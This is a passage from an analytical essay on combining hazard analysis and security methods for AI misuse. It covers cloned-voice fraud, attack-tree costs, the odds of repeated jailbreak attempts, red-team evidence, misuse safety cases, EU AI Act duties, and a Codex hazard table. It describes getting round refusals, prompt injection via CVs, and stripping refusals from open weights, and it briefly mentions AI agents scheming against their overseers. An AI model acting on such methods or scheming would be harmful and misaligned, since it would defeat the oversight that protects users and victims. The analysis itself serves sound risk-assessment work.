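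The total cost of the fraud rises by only $90, to $420, because the opportunist can go to the rival service for $150 instead of paying the extra $540. The total would still be $420 if the provider spent heavily to make its consent check impossible to pass. The $90 increase is enough to stop the opportunist in this example, but only because his budget happens to lie between $330 and $420.

The gang's costs are different because one bribed employee could approve copies for all 100 families, so the bribe costs $20 a family. That is cheaper than repeated attempts at the consent check, and the gang's total is $290 a family. Hiding the score doesn't affect the gang, because it wasn't going to make repeated attempts.

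The table shows the lowest total cost for each adversary as the provider and the bank add safeguards, assuming that requiring a second employee rules out bribery and that the bank's checks on unusual payments raise the cost of making the call and collecting the money from $250 to $400.

| Safeguards | Opportunist (can spend $400) | Gang (can spend $500 a family) |
|---|---|---|
| Original consent check only | $330 | $290 |
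| Hidden score and limited attempts | $420 | $290 |
| The same, and a second employee for exceptions | $420 | $420 |
| All of these, and the bank's checks | $570 | $570 |

The bank's checks add their full $150 to the adversary's total cost because he has to collect the money however he obtained the voice. Improving the consent check raises the total only until another way of obtaining the voice becomes cheaper. An analyst who can add $150 to the adversary's costs should therefore look first at the steps he can't avoid. Those steps take place on Rose's phone and at her bank, where the provider has no authority.

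The totals depend on the prices chosen, and real prices also go out of date. Brookman cites research in which free AI services cut the cost of a personalised phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents. The analyst would have to re-estimate the costs periodically, though the rule for combining them stays the same.

Switching to a rival service is the most realistic attack in the tree. In 2025, a fraudster whom Descript or Resemble AI turned away could have gone to one of the four companies that asked only for a statement. He could also have run free software on his own computer, where no provider could ask about consent. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, acknowledged to the technology news site The Register that such software complicates matters, but she thought it was still worth pressing American companies to do better.

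Brookman's testimony partly supports her, since he says that in the vast majority of cases fraudsters use commercial tools instead of building their own. But many commercial tools are now easy to misuse, and if those tools became stricter, fraudsters might switch to free software. The opportunist would probably find switching harder than the gang, which could pay someone with the right skills once and use the result on every family.

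A single provider can't do much about its rivals, but it could warn them about customers it has banned or support rules that apply to every provider. Consumer Reports wants the authorities to enforce existing consumer protection laws more strongly, which could raise the cost of using a careless service. In the invented example, if every rival caused the fraudster at least $600 worth of trouble, the provider's own improvements would have their full effect.

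### Comparing the results

Both analyses lead to some of the same safeguards, but each also leads to some that the other leaves out.

| Safeguard | How STPA-Sec leads to it | How the security analysis leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit repeated attempts | A block ends too soon | Repeated attempts are the opportunist's cheapest option |
| Require a second employee for exceptions | Deliberate scenario with a bribe | Bribery is the gang's cheapest option |
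| Let the bank hold unusual payments | The bank can stop Rose's order | Every route requires the adversary to collect the money |
| Get abuse reports to the safety team quickly | A block comes too late | Not found |
| Give one team the final say on blocks | Two teams control the same account | Not found |
| Offer Daniel another way to delete the copy | A block stops the wrong request | Not found |
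| Hide the score and the pass mark | Not found | The score helps a fraudster improve his attempts |
| Work for rules that also bind rival services | Not found | A rival is the next cheapest option |

Only the STPA analysis found the slow abuse reports, mostly because of how the two methods work. STPA requires analysts to ask whether a command could come too late, which leads them to the feedback that should have prompted it. An attack tree contains the things an adversary has to do, and the gang doesn't have to do anything to make the bank's reports slow. The security analyst might still have found the delay if she had estimated the time as well as the money each step would take, because the gang can call more families while its account stays open.

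A provider that learns about a scam call twelve days later is too late to help the victim and can at best protect other people. IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026) reports the testimony of Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian whose ordeal with a clone of her daughter's voice lasted five and a half hours.

The method also reveals the conflict between the two teams, because the control structure shows them side by side with their commands and feedback. The attack tree includes the support team only as people a fraudster could bribe. It leaves out the support worker who, in good faith, lifts too many blocks because his manager wants happy customers, even though he also makes the fraudster's work easier.

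The two methods conflict over whether to show customers their score. STPA encourages analysts to look for missing feedback, so when Daniel fails the check because of his cold, it seems sensible to show him his score so that he knows what went wrong. A security analyst asks what a fraudster could learn from the same number. The provider can partly address both concerns by telling customers that a recording is noisy or too short, without telling them how close they came to passing. But it shouldn't rely too heavily on keeping the pass mark secret, because a bribed employee could reveal it.

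The rival service is missing from the hazard analysis mainly because of where the analyst drew the boundary. She followed Leveson and Thomas's advice to include the parts that the designers have some control over, and the provider doesn't control its competitors. If she worked for a regulator with power over the whole industry, she would include every service and could easily notice that a block at one has no effect at another. The security analyst included the rival because she chose to put Rose's money at the top of her tree. If she had put "get past our consent check" there instead, the rival would not have appeared.

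Whether an analyst notices Daniel's trouble deleting the copy also depends on how the analysis is set up. The hazard analyst found it by counting deletion requests as "requests", and would have missed it by applying the same four questions only to requests for new copies. The security analyst could have found it by considering a fraudster who wants to stop Daniel from deleting the copy, but she gave her adversaries only one goal.

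Some of the agreement may also come from the analyst. If the same person does both analyses, she has already thought of the bribed employee by the time she draws the tree. Two teams working separately might agree less, and one invented example can't show which method finds more in practice.

Among Consumer Reports' recommendations, Brookman lists a safeguard that neither analysis found, automatic filters that refuse to generate phrases common in scams. Such a filter might stop the copy of Daniel's voice from asking for bail. Either method could have led to it. The hazard analyst could have noticed that the consent check receives two recordings but never the text that the customer wants the copy to read, and the security analyst could have added getting that text past the provider as another step. Both analysts concentrated on whether Daniel had consented and didn't ask what the fraudster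 wanted his voice to say.

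## Whether deliberate harm can be given a probability

The security analyst at the voice-cloning service estimated what each step of the fraud would cost, but not how likely anyone was to attempt it. Safety engineers usually want that probability too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of aviation. The US regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can check a design against this limit by estimating how often each part fails and combining the estimates. This is probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates risk from the probabilities of events and the size of their consequences.

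Murray and colleagues want AI developers to make similar estimates for deliberate misuse. Many security specialists doubt that anyone can, because an adversary chooses which event happens. If he finds out which failures the engineers thought too unlikely to guard against, he can cause one of those.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Developers who worry about accidents usually try to minimise an average. If *x* is a situation that the system might meet, *p*(*x*) is how often it occurs and *L*(*x*) is the harm that results, then

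average loss = Σ *p*(*x*) × *L*(*x*).

The calculation multiplies the harm in each situation by how often that situation occurs, then adds up the results. It assumes that the frequencies stay roughly the same whatever the developer does.

A developer who worries about an adversary tries to minimise a maximum:

worst-case loss = max *L*(*x*), over every *x* that the adversary can bring about.

Here the developer considers everything the adversary could do and takes the most harmful result. The analysis no longer uses frequencies, because the adversary can cause that result on purpose.

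Qi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fault that might occur by accident one time in a million, but every time if an attacker controls what leads to it. Suppose that on one trip in a million, a pattern of shadows blinds the driverless train's obstacle detector, and the crash costs $10 million. The average loss is $10 a trip, which a railway might accept. If an attacker can paint the same pattern on the track, the worst-case loss is $10 million. Making the shadows half as common would reduce the average loss to $5 a trip but would not change the worst-case loss.

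To use the worst-case formula, somebody has to write a threat model, which lists what the adversary can bring about. If the list includes everything physically possible, the worst case is always a disaster, and the formula can't distinguish a good design from a bad one. If the list is too short, the result is as misleading as an average based on wrong probabilities.

The two formulas are often combined. In adversarial training, a developer searches for the change to each training picture that maximizes the model's error, then averages that error over all the pictures.

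In *The Notion of Security Risk*, a book chapter about safety standards for electrical equipment, Peter Ladkin goes further and argues that probability has no place in security engineering. He imagines a device that cuts off a building's electricity when current leaks. Experience suggests that it malfunctions once a year, and the safety analysis relies on that figure. An intruder who gets in through the building's smart meter can reprogram the device to malfunction, wait for somebody to reset it, and do the same the next day. The hazard now occurs daily, although the engineers' estimate was sound when they made it.

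Ladkin would replace the probability with five levels. At the lowest, nobody knows about the vulnerability. At the second, somebody knows about it but can't exploit it. At the third, somebody has a working exploit. At the fourth, they also have a way to get it into the system, and at the highest, the exploit is already installed. The analyst combines the level with the severity of the harm. Whether anybody then uses the exploit depends on motives. An attacker might act, for example, because he has just quarrelled with a lover. Ladkin thinks engineers can't estimate these motives.

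This argument is convincing for one attacker but less so for thousands. Insurers can price burglary cover without knowing what any individual burglar intends, because the total number of burglaries usually changes slowly. Phone fraud with cloned voices may be similar, since it involves many criminals and victims and leaves some record of complaints. Sabotage of a railway by a foreign intelligence service leaves no such record. Even for common crimes, the record becomes a poor guide when criminals find a cheaper method.

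### Three sums

Suppose the driverless train has three safeguards against closing its doors on a passenger, and each misses one passenger in a hundred. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same passenger is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. But suppose all three report to the same computer, and that computer gives a false "all clear" one time in a thousand. The chance of an accident is then about one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than the product suggested. An attacker who can take over the computer can defeat all three safeguards whenever he likes.

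This calculation shows how much a risk estimate depends on finding shared weaknesses. It doesn't by itself refute probabilistic risk assessment, because safety engineers know about these weaknesses and try to include them in their estimates. But a shared weakness that rarely causes an accident may hardly appear in the records, and an attacker will be looking for that kind of weakness. Safety cases for AI have the same problem. Murray and colleagues note that simple ways of combining the probabilities of several claims often rely on doubtful assumptions of independence.

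Repeated attempts cause a different problem. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail on one harmful request in 10,000, and somebody writes a program that makes 10,000 varied attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, which is about 0.37. So the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. With 1,000 attempts it would be about 10%, and with 30,000 about 95%. A failure rate that sounds tiny for one careless user may therefore offer little protection against a patient one. The sum treats the attempts as independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal would do better, and one who kept sending the same request might never succeed.

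The arithmetic also limits what developers can learn from their own tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a test without any failures provides. AdvBench is a public collection of 520 harmful prompts. If a chatbot fails on one such prompt in a hundred, 520 independent prompts will almost certainly reveal the problem. If it fails on one in 10,000, then about 95% of the time they will reveal nothing. The attacker with the program would still have his 63% chance despite the developer's perfect test result.

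Adding more prompts provides only limited evidence about rare failures. For failures rarer than about one in 70,000, Kaur finds that even a perfect result on 100,000 prompts wouldn't halve the odds that a model is twice as dangerous as its developer hopes. Skilled testers can provide much stronger evidence. Kaur gives the example of a team that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the failure rate in question is one in a thousand, a single failed attempt by that team is about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary test prompts. But if a team can break safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

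The third sum concerns attackers who switch targets. A railway expects one sticker attack a year, at either of two stations with equal probability, and each attack costs it $100,000 in delays. Guards at the northern station would reduce the cost of an attack there to $10,000. If the attacker keeps choosing at random, the expected cost becomes

0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $100,000 = $55,000,

which is a saving of $45,000. If he sees the guards and always goes to the southern station, the cost is still $100,000 and the guards have saved nothing. Real attackers may not be so flexible. If half of those who would have chosen the northern station went south, the railway would still save $22,500. But to predict the saving, it has to predict how attackers will respond to the guards, which its record of past attacks can't tell it.

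### The dispute over terrorism risk

American specialists long debated whether to use such probabilities for terrorism. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security produced a computer-based assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. The department divided an attack into a sequence of events and asked experts for the probability of each event, including the terrorists' decisions.

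A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in 2008 and recommended against using it. The committee found mathematical mistakes and needless complexity, but it objected mainly to how the assessment treated terrorists. For problems this complex, it wrote, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee added that the assessment modelled terrorists' decisions as independent of the potential consequences of an attack, such as how many people it would kill.

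The committee considered probability theory suitable for the task and saw no need for an alternative. It wanted analysts to describe what terrorists are trying to achieve and what they can see of the defences, and then work out what the terrorists would probably do. The Department of Homeland Security accepted most of the committee's conclusions and put several into practice in its 2008 assessment.

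American agencies used a simpler formula to decide which infrastructure to protect. It multiplies the threat (the probability of an attack) by the vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and the consequence. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) objects that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that the formula leaves out the correlations between them.

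Multiplying average threat by average vulnerability can rank risks wrongly when the two are correlated. For example, a depot has a guard on half of all nights, and a break-in succeeds only when he is away. A thief who watches the depot tries on one night in ten, always when the guard is away. Multiplying the average threat (0.1) by the average vulnerability (0.5) gives 0.05 successful break-ins a night, but the true figure is 0.1. At a second depot, thieves also try on one night in ten, and the lock fails in 60% of attempts, which gives 0.06. The formula therefore ranks the second depot as more dangerous, although the first has more successful break-ins.

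Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in 2010. Brown and Cox (2011) quote their main claims in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Ezell and colleagues considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorists are not fundamentally different from natural hazards or machines in this respect.

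This defence has merit. If a probability expresses the analyst's uncertainty, she doesn't need a long record of similar attacks to give one. She can be unsure whether Ladkin's attacker has quarrelled with his lover and still think he is unlikely to attack today. A government also has to divide its budget somehow, and any division suggests a view about which attacks matter most. Stating the probabilities at least lets other people argue with them. Their version of the formula also deals with the depots, because it uses the probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs". That probability is 1 for the first depot, which gives the correct result.

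Brown and Cox reply that the analyst can't supply that number without knowing how the attacker decides. A patient thief waits for an almost certain success and a less patient one accepts worse odds, so the same depot has a different vulnerability for each of them. An attacker may also use the analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and a terrorist who knows the ranking avoids the top two because he expects strong defences and the bottom two because they would probably fail. He chooses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely have a probability of zero. If he instead picks whatever the experts rank first, their prediction is correct even if they ranked the attacks at random.

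Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can do his own research. In another of their examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which would reduce the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, which would reduce the deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analyst would predict plan B and recommend preparing only for that.

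But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. If it will, he uses it. If it won't, he switches to plan A. The expected numbers of lives saved are then:

- Prepare heavily for B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- Prepare lightly for both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The conventional recommendation saves 36,000 fewer lives. If the attacker can't do the research, however, that recommendation is right, because light preparation for both plans would save only 480,000. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out consider every set of probabilities that fits the known facts and choose the option with the smallest maximum expected loss.

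Ezell and a colleague objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the proposed methods would work at real scale. Brown and Cox (2011) reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They also cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, in which they say experts tended to do slightly worse than random guesses. In another of their examples, a project to predict international crises, simple models came close to the target of 80% accuracy, largely by assuming that things would stay as they were. A model that relies only on this assumption misses the start of every new conflict.

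They are right about the logic of counterexamples, but their examples can't show how often real attackers behave like this, and few terrorists have a copy of the government's rankings. The two-plan example also uses probabilities throughout, for the success of each plan and for what the attacker's research will reveal. It therefore supports the committee's position, that the defender should work out the attacker's choice and can still estimate the rest, better than it supports a ban on probabilities.

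Several models treat the attacker as an intelligent adversary. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* presents one in which the defender divides a limited budget to minimise the maximum risk from an attack. Gregory Parnell and two colleagues at the US Military Academy proposed a sequence of three decisions, in which the defender prepares, the attacker responds and the defender reacts. According to Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, they still saw an important role for probability in assessing attackers' capabilities, the vulnerability of targets and the consequences of attacks.

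These models need assumptions about the attacker's aims, which the defender may get wrong. Game theorists often assume that the two sides share knowledge about each other. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that drops this assumption. This is more realistic, but the defender has to estimate more.

Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, proposes a similar division of work for military cyberattacks. Intelligence experts judge whether an adversary will choose an attack, and he estimates only whether the attack would succeed. In his example, which concerns a drone, he starts with the 83 confirmed cases in American records of insiders passing on information between 1985 and 2017. He converts these into a chance of about one in a million that any given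 person is such an insider, then raises it to one in 100,000 by assuming that nine out of ten are never caught. If 50 people have access to the drone's encryption key, the chance that one of them is an insider who would hand it over is 0.0005.

Bryant's best argument for using numbers is that they can be shown to be wrong. If experts give attacks numerical chances of success, such as 7%, testers can compare many of these predictions with what happens, whereas a rating of "medium" fits almost any result. But his figure for insiders is based on the threat being spread evenly among employees. A foreign intelligence service that wants the key might look for whichever of the 50 people has the largest debts. The average for all military employees would then greatly underestimate the risk. Bryant's own distinction doesn't solve this problem, because recruiting the insider is part of carrying out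 the attack.

### Risk estimates for misused AI models

Most AI developers' safety policies set limits on what a model can do. Murray and colleagues point out that a capability is only a source of risk, and that the harm also depends on who uses it, how often and against whom. They estimate four things: the number of people attempting a certain kind of attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For example, if 100 fraudsters make 50 attempts each, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $8,000, the expected damage is

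100 × 50 × 0.02 × $8,000 = $800,000 a year.

If a new model lets each fraudster make 150 attempts, the damage rises to $2.4 million, and $1.6 million of that is due to the model. In the actual method, experts give a range for each number, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from the ranges to show how uncertain the total is. Murray and colleagues rely on experts because there is still little data on harm from AI.

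*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing limits on misuse on expected harm. The National Research Council's objection applies to part of this work, because experts directly estimate the numbers of attackers and attempts, which depend on adversaries' decisions. The method does at least include estimates of how a more capable model would change those numbers. It would be less reliable for predicting what fraudsters will do after a developer blocks them.

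Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to include some of that response. They describe a hypothetical developer who wants to show that an AI assistant adds only a small risk of large-scale harm by novices. The developer measures how much work people have to do to get round the safeguards, rather than estimating the probability that a safeguard fails, and then asks how many would give up.

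Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. Paid testers then try to get the assistant to fulfil these requests, and the developer plots how many each tester gets fulfilled against the time spent. If a tester would have lost an account, the developer lets the test continue but adds the time a real user would need to get a new one. The resulting curve shows how long the safeguards delay an attacker.

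The developer combines this with estimates of how long novices are willing to keep trying. In the formula

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

*R* is the expected damage per year, *a* is the number of attempts per year, and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how many people are willing to spend time *t*, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of success if they do. The integral is the average chance of success.

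Suppose, for example, that the testers spend two hours evading safeguards for every hour of useful work. A person willing to spend 12 weeks then gets only 4 weeks of useful work done, so his chance of success falls to what it would have been after 4 weeks without safeguards.

| Time the person will spend | Share of people | Chance without the assistant | Chance with an unprotected assistant | Chance with safeguards |
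|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 40% | 0.25% | 5% | 1% |
| 30 weeks | 10% | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.3% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

With ten attempts a year and $50 million of damage from each success, the expected annual damage is $1.5 million without the assistant, $22.5 million with the assistant but no safeguards, and $4 million with the assistant and safeguards. The assistant with safeguards therefore adds $2.5 million a year, which the developer compares with the limit it has set.

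The estimate is only as good as the testers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that researchers got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections when they tailored their attacks to those defences. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the testers to be more skilled than the novices, to earn large sums for succeeding, and to keep testing after the assistant is released.

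Clymer and colleagues admit that some assumptions in their model are false, though they think a developer can make all of them cautious. For example, the model assumes that attempts are independent and that their number stays fixed. This would fail if somebody published a jailbreak that worked on every request, because it would help everyone at once, like the shared weakness in the train's safeguards. They simulate that case separately. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices need time to do anything with the answers, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic.

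The approach works best for harm that requires weeks of help. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to justify when a few requests are enough. A fraudster, for example, may need only one good letter. They also describe the calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It still improves on a simple failure rate because it includes a burden that attackers care about.

A developer that gives probabilities only to harm without human malice, and treats human attacks separately, still has to justify a probability for AI agents that may behave like adversaries. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an example safety case that sets a limit of 1 in 20,000 for harm without human malice. Half of that limit is for mistakes and half is for scheming, in which an AI agent secretly works against the people in charge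 of it. Such an agent might adapt to safeguards much as a human attacker does.

### Hazard analysis without probabilities

Supporters of STPA can answer that the objection does not apply to their method. The analyst assumes worst-case conditions instead of multiplying the failure rates of the three safeguards. She can write a scenario in which all three report an empty doorway, then look for a way to keep the passenger safe. Her analysis is the same whether an attacker would try once or 10,000 times.

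STPA shows that safety engineering doesn't have to depend on failure rates. This gives it an advantage over FMEA, whose scores include a rating for how often each failure occurs, so an STPA team can't dismiss a scenario just because it has never happened by accident.

STPA doesn't measure how much risk remains. Suppose a team finds 40 scenarios and deals with 35 of them. The other five might be trivial, or they might account for most of the danger, and STPA wouldn't show which. The team couldn't use STPA alone to show that an aircraft meets the limit of one failure in a billion flight hours, or that an AI assistant adds less than a certain amount of damage a year. The team would also struggle to choose between two safeguards if it could afford only one.

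The team can rank scenarios by severity, and address those in which a passenger is crushed before those in which a train is delayed. But two scenarios may both end in a death even though one requires a foreign intelligence service and the other only a teenager with a sticker. To put the easier attack first, the team has to estimate how much effort each one takes, as the security analyst did with her attack tree.

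Estimating the probability of deliberate harm matters less when designers can remove the hazard, as a railway can by fitting weaker door motors. The maker of a writing assistant can't prevent every fraudulent love letter without blocking all love letters. It has to decide how much fraud to accept in return for helping everybody else, and even a rough estimate is more useful for that decision than a complete list of scenarios.

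## Whether hazard analysis covers misuse of a product that works as designed

When a fraudster uses a writing assistant to write an affectionate letter, the assistant works as intended and he does not attack it, but somebody may still lose their savings. This makes the case difficult for both safety engineers and security specialists, and neither group can simply leave it to the other.

In a 2016 footnote, Amodei and colleagues distinguish "security" from "abuse", which shows why such cases are awkward. They use "security" for attacks against a legitimate machine learning system, as when a criminal tries to fool a face recognition system. They use "abuse" for attacks by a system that an adversary controls, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website.

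The fraudster fits neither description well. He isn't attacking the assistant, and he controls it only by typing requests. A legitimate company trained it, runs it and could stop serving him. The company's own analysis could also do the most good in this arrangement, where the company is honest and the customer is dishonest.

### The safeguard as asset and the harmful purpose as hazard

Security specialists can bring misuse into their framework by treating the safeguard as an asset to protect. Qi and colleagues describe a chatbot's refusals as a critical property of the system. A user who talks the chatbot out of refusing has damaged the integrity of that property, much as if he had altered a protected file. Qi and colleagues add that the people who first tested language models for harmful answers seldom used the attacks that security researchers already knew.

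But this covers only misuse that a safeguard forbids. It doesn't cover a fraudster who asks for a letter to "a woman I met online", because no safeguard forbids that request.

A safety engineer can define the hazard as the service helping someone who is using it to harm others. This definition covers cases where a polite request is enough as well as cases where the assistant's refusal fails, and it follows Leveson and Thomas's advice to leave the cause out of the hazard. But the assistant may be in exactly the same state when it writes an affectionate letter for an honest suitor as when it writes one for someone who means to harm the recipient. If the analyst takes "worst-case conditions" literally, every affectionate letter is hazardous, because any of them could go to a victim.

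An analyst can define a more useful hazard by looking at a longer period. For example, an account may keep receiving help after requesting the same love letter for forty different names. The company can observe that state and end it, although the first few victims may already have received their letters.

Security and hazard analysis give very different results for a model with no safeguards. An assistant that writes whatever anyone asks has no refusals to break, so a developer who counted only broken safeguards could improve its record by removing them all. Qi and colleagues avoid this result because they want developers to pursue both safety and security. They treat preventing malicious use as a safety aim first, which gives the developer a reason to install refusals, and security then protects those refusals. The security answer therefore depends on an earlier decision about what to forbid.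 The hazard analyst can identify the problem, since her control structure shows requests going in and letters coming out with nothing in between.

A model with public weights is harder to analyse with either safety engineering or security methods. Anyone who has the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model and change it. Suppose the developer trained the model to refuse to help with fraud, and a fraudster retrains his copy until it no longer refuses. It is hard to call this an attack on the safeguard, because an attack makes a system do what its operator has forbidden, and the fraudster now operates this copy himself.

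The hazard is still easy to describe after a developer publishes a model's weights, but the developer can no longer block accounts or read requests. Its last effective decisions come before release, when it chooses the training data and decides whether to publish the weights. An analyst could apply STPA to those decisions, but would lose much of the method's usual benefit because the developer can't correct a bad release after hearing about the harm.

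### Whether a crime can be foreseeable misuse

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, instructs the committees that write safety standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. The guide defines this misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Standing on a chair to change a light bulb is a typical example.

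Guide 51 also sets an order for reducing the risk, starting with safer design, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users. Safer design comes first because even well-designed guards can fail or be defeated, and people may not follow instructions.

The definition does not mention the law, and email fraud is very predictable, so on a plain reading it would count as foreseeable misuse. But the note under the definition gives children, elderly people and people with disabilities as examples, which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of accidents. A medical-device version of the definition, published by the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, adds that foreseeable misuse can be intentional. That doesn't settle whether malicious misuse counts, because misuse can be intentional without being malicious, as when a nurse silences an alarm so that a patient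 can sleep.

*Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), guidance from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, limits foreseeable misuse to "lawful and readily predictable human behavior" in good faith. It uses the term "abuse" for conduct that the user knows is unlawful. Manufacturers generally don't need to consider abuse, but security is one of the exceptions.

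The guidance isn't binding, but it shows how misuse can be left out of both analyses. The safety team may leave the fraudster's letter to the security team, which may find nothing that he has attacked. The category of abuse also includes both uses that the manufacturer could not have anticipated and illegal uses that everybody can anticipate. Ignorance is a good excuse only for not planning for the first kind.

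The best reason for excluding crimes is that a knife maker would otherwise have to prevent stabbings. IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), a standard for designing user interfaces also known as IEC 62366-1, suggests a better way to limit the manufacturer's duty. Its process covers correct use and honest mistakes. Analysts can also use it to identify the risks of "abnormal use", but not to assess or reduce them.

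To count as abnormal use, an act or omission must be deliberate, violate normal use, and pose a risk that the manufacturer could not reasonably control through the interface. Sabotage is one example. A deliberate act is therefore not abnormal use if a reasonable change to the interface would prevent it. Even when an act is abnormal, the manufacturer still has to consider controls outside the interface.

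The same test would work well for a voice-cloning service. If the service only asks customers to tick a box confirming that they have permission, a fraudster can lie and tick it. The company couldn't dismiss his deliberate lie as abnormal use if requiring a live reading of a random text would stop many such liars at a modest cost. If the company added that requirement and he hired an impersonator to pass it, the company would have a better excuse, though it might still have to monitor what he did with the voice. A knife maker can't make a comparable change, because a knife that couldn't stab anyone would be of little use for cooking.

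### Misuse and attacks in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in nearly the same way as Guide 51, but adds misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition does not require the behaviour to be lawful.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose. Providers must then estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. But the article's requirement to reduce risks refers only to those identified in the first step, which mentions only the intended purpose. A provider could therefore argue that it must evaluate the risks of misuse but doesn't have to reduce them.

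That reading is hard to reconcile with the EU AI Act's *Recital 65*, an explanatory passage on measures against foreseeable misuse. It says these measures should not require the provider to give the system specific additional training, although it encourages such training where appropriate. This is a large concession for language models, because developers mostly teach them to refuse requests through training.

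Paragraph 3 of Article 9 limits the provider's duties to risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design and development or by giving users adequate technical information. This limit resembles the one in the medical-device standard. It also weakens the argument for excluding crimes, because a provider would have to deal only with the crimes it could reasonably make harder.

Article 15 of the Act, whose text Smuha (2025) introduces in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system is used or what it produces. Its examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article would cover a job applicant who hides instructions to a hiring system in his CV, but not an employer who uses the same system to reject trade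 union members, because the employer is an authorised user and hasn't exploited a vulnerability. The Act's risk management rules cover the employer's conduct only if an unlawful act can be foreseeable misuse.

The Act doesn't answer that question directly. CEN and CENELEC are writing the technical standards that will support the Act. If they kept the line from their 2021 guidance, a provider could follow the standards and leave the employer out of its analysis.

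Providers have some time before they need an answer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

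Neither article would cover the fraudster's letter, because a general writing assistant isn't normally a high-risk system. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can meet by following the EU's code of practice.

### How OpenAI rated malicious users of Codex

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to include malicious users in a hazard analysis. It analysed Codex, a model for writing computer code that OpenAI introduced in 2021. The researchers explain that they first tested what Codex could do, because the hazards of such a model were poorly understood. They then gave each hazard a severity and a probability, and used the combination to decide whether OpenAI could accept the risk.

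| Hazard | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| State actors or others use Codex to build weapons or other safety-critical systems | Catastrophic, improbable: acceptable with management review | Major, improbable: acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias against some groups | Critical, probable: unacceptable | Critical, occasional: senior management decides |
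| Codex adds more bugs to code that already has some | Critical, probable: unacceptable | Critical, occasional: senior management decides |

The first row shows that an analyst can quite easily include people who mean harm in a hazard table. Khlaaf and colleagues based the low probability on Codex's ability to handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks, rather than on a guess about those people's motives. They also required OpenAI to keep testing the model's abilities. That was sensible, because current models can write and connect many parts of a large program, so the reason for the low rating no longer holds.

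The claimed effect of the controls is less convincing. Khlaaf and colleagues proposed limiting the number of requests and the generation of helper functions, small pieces of code that support a larger program. In the table, these limits reduce the severity but not the probability. A limit on requests might well slow down someone building a weapon, but it wouldn't make the finished weapon less deadly.

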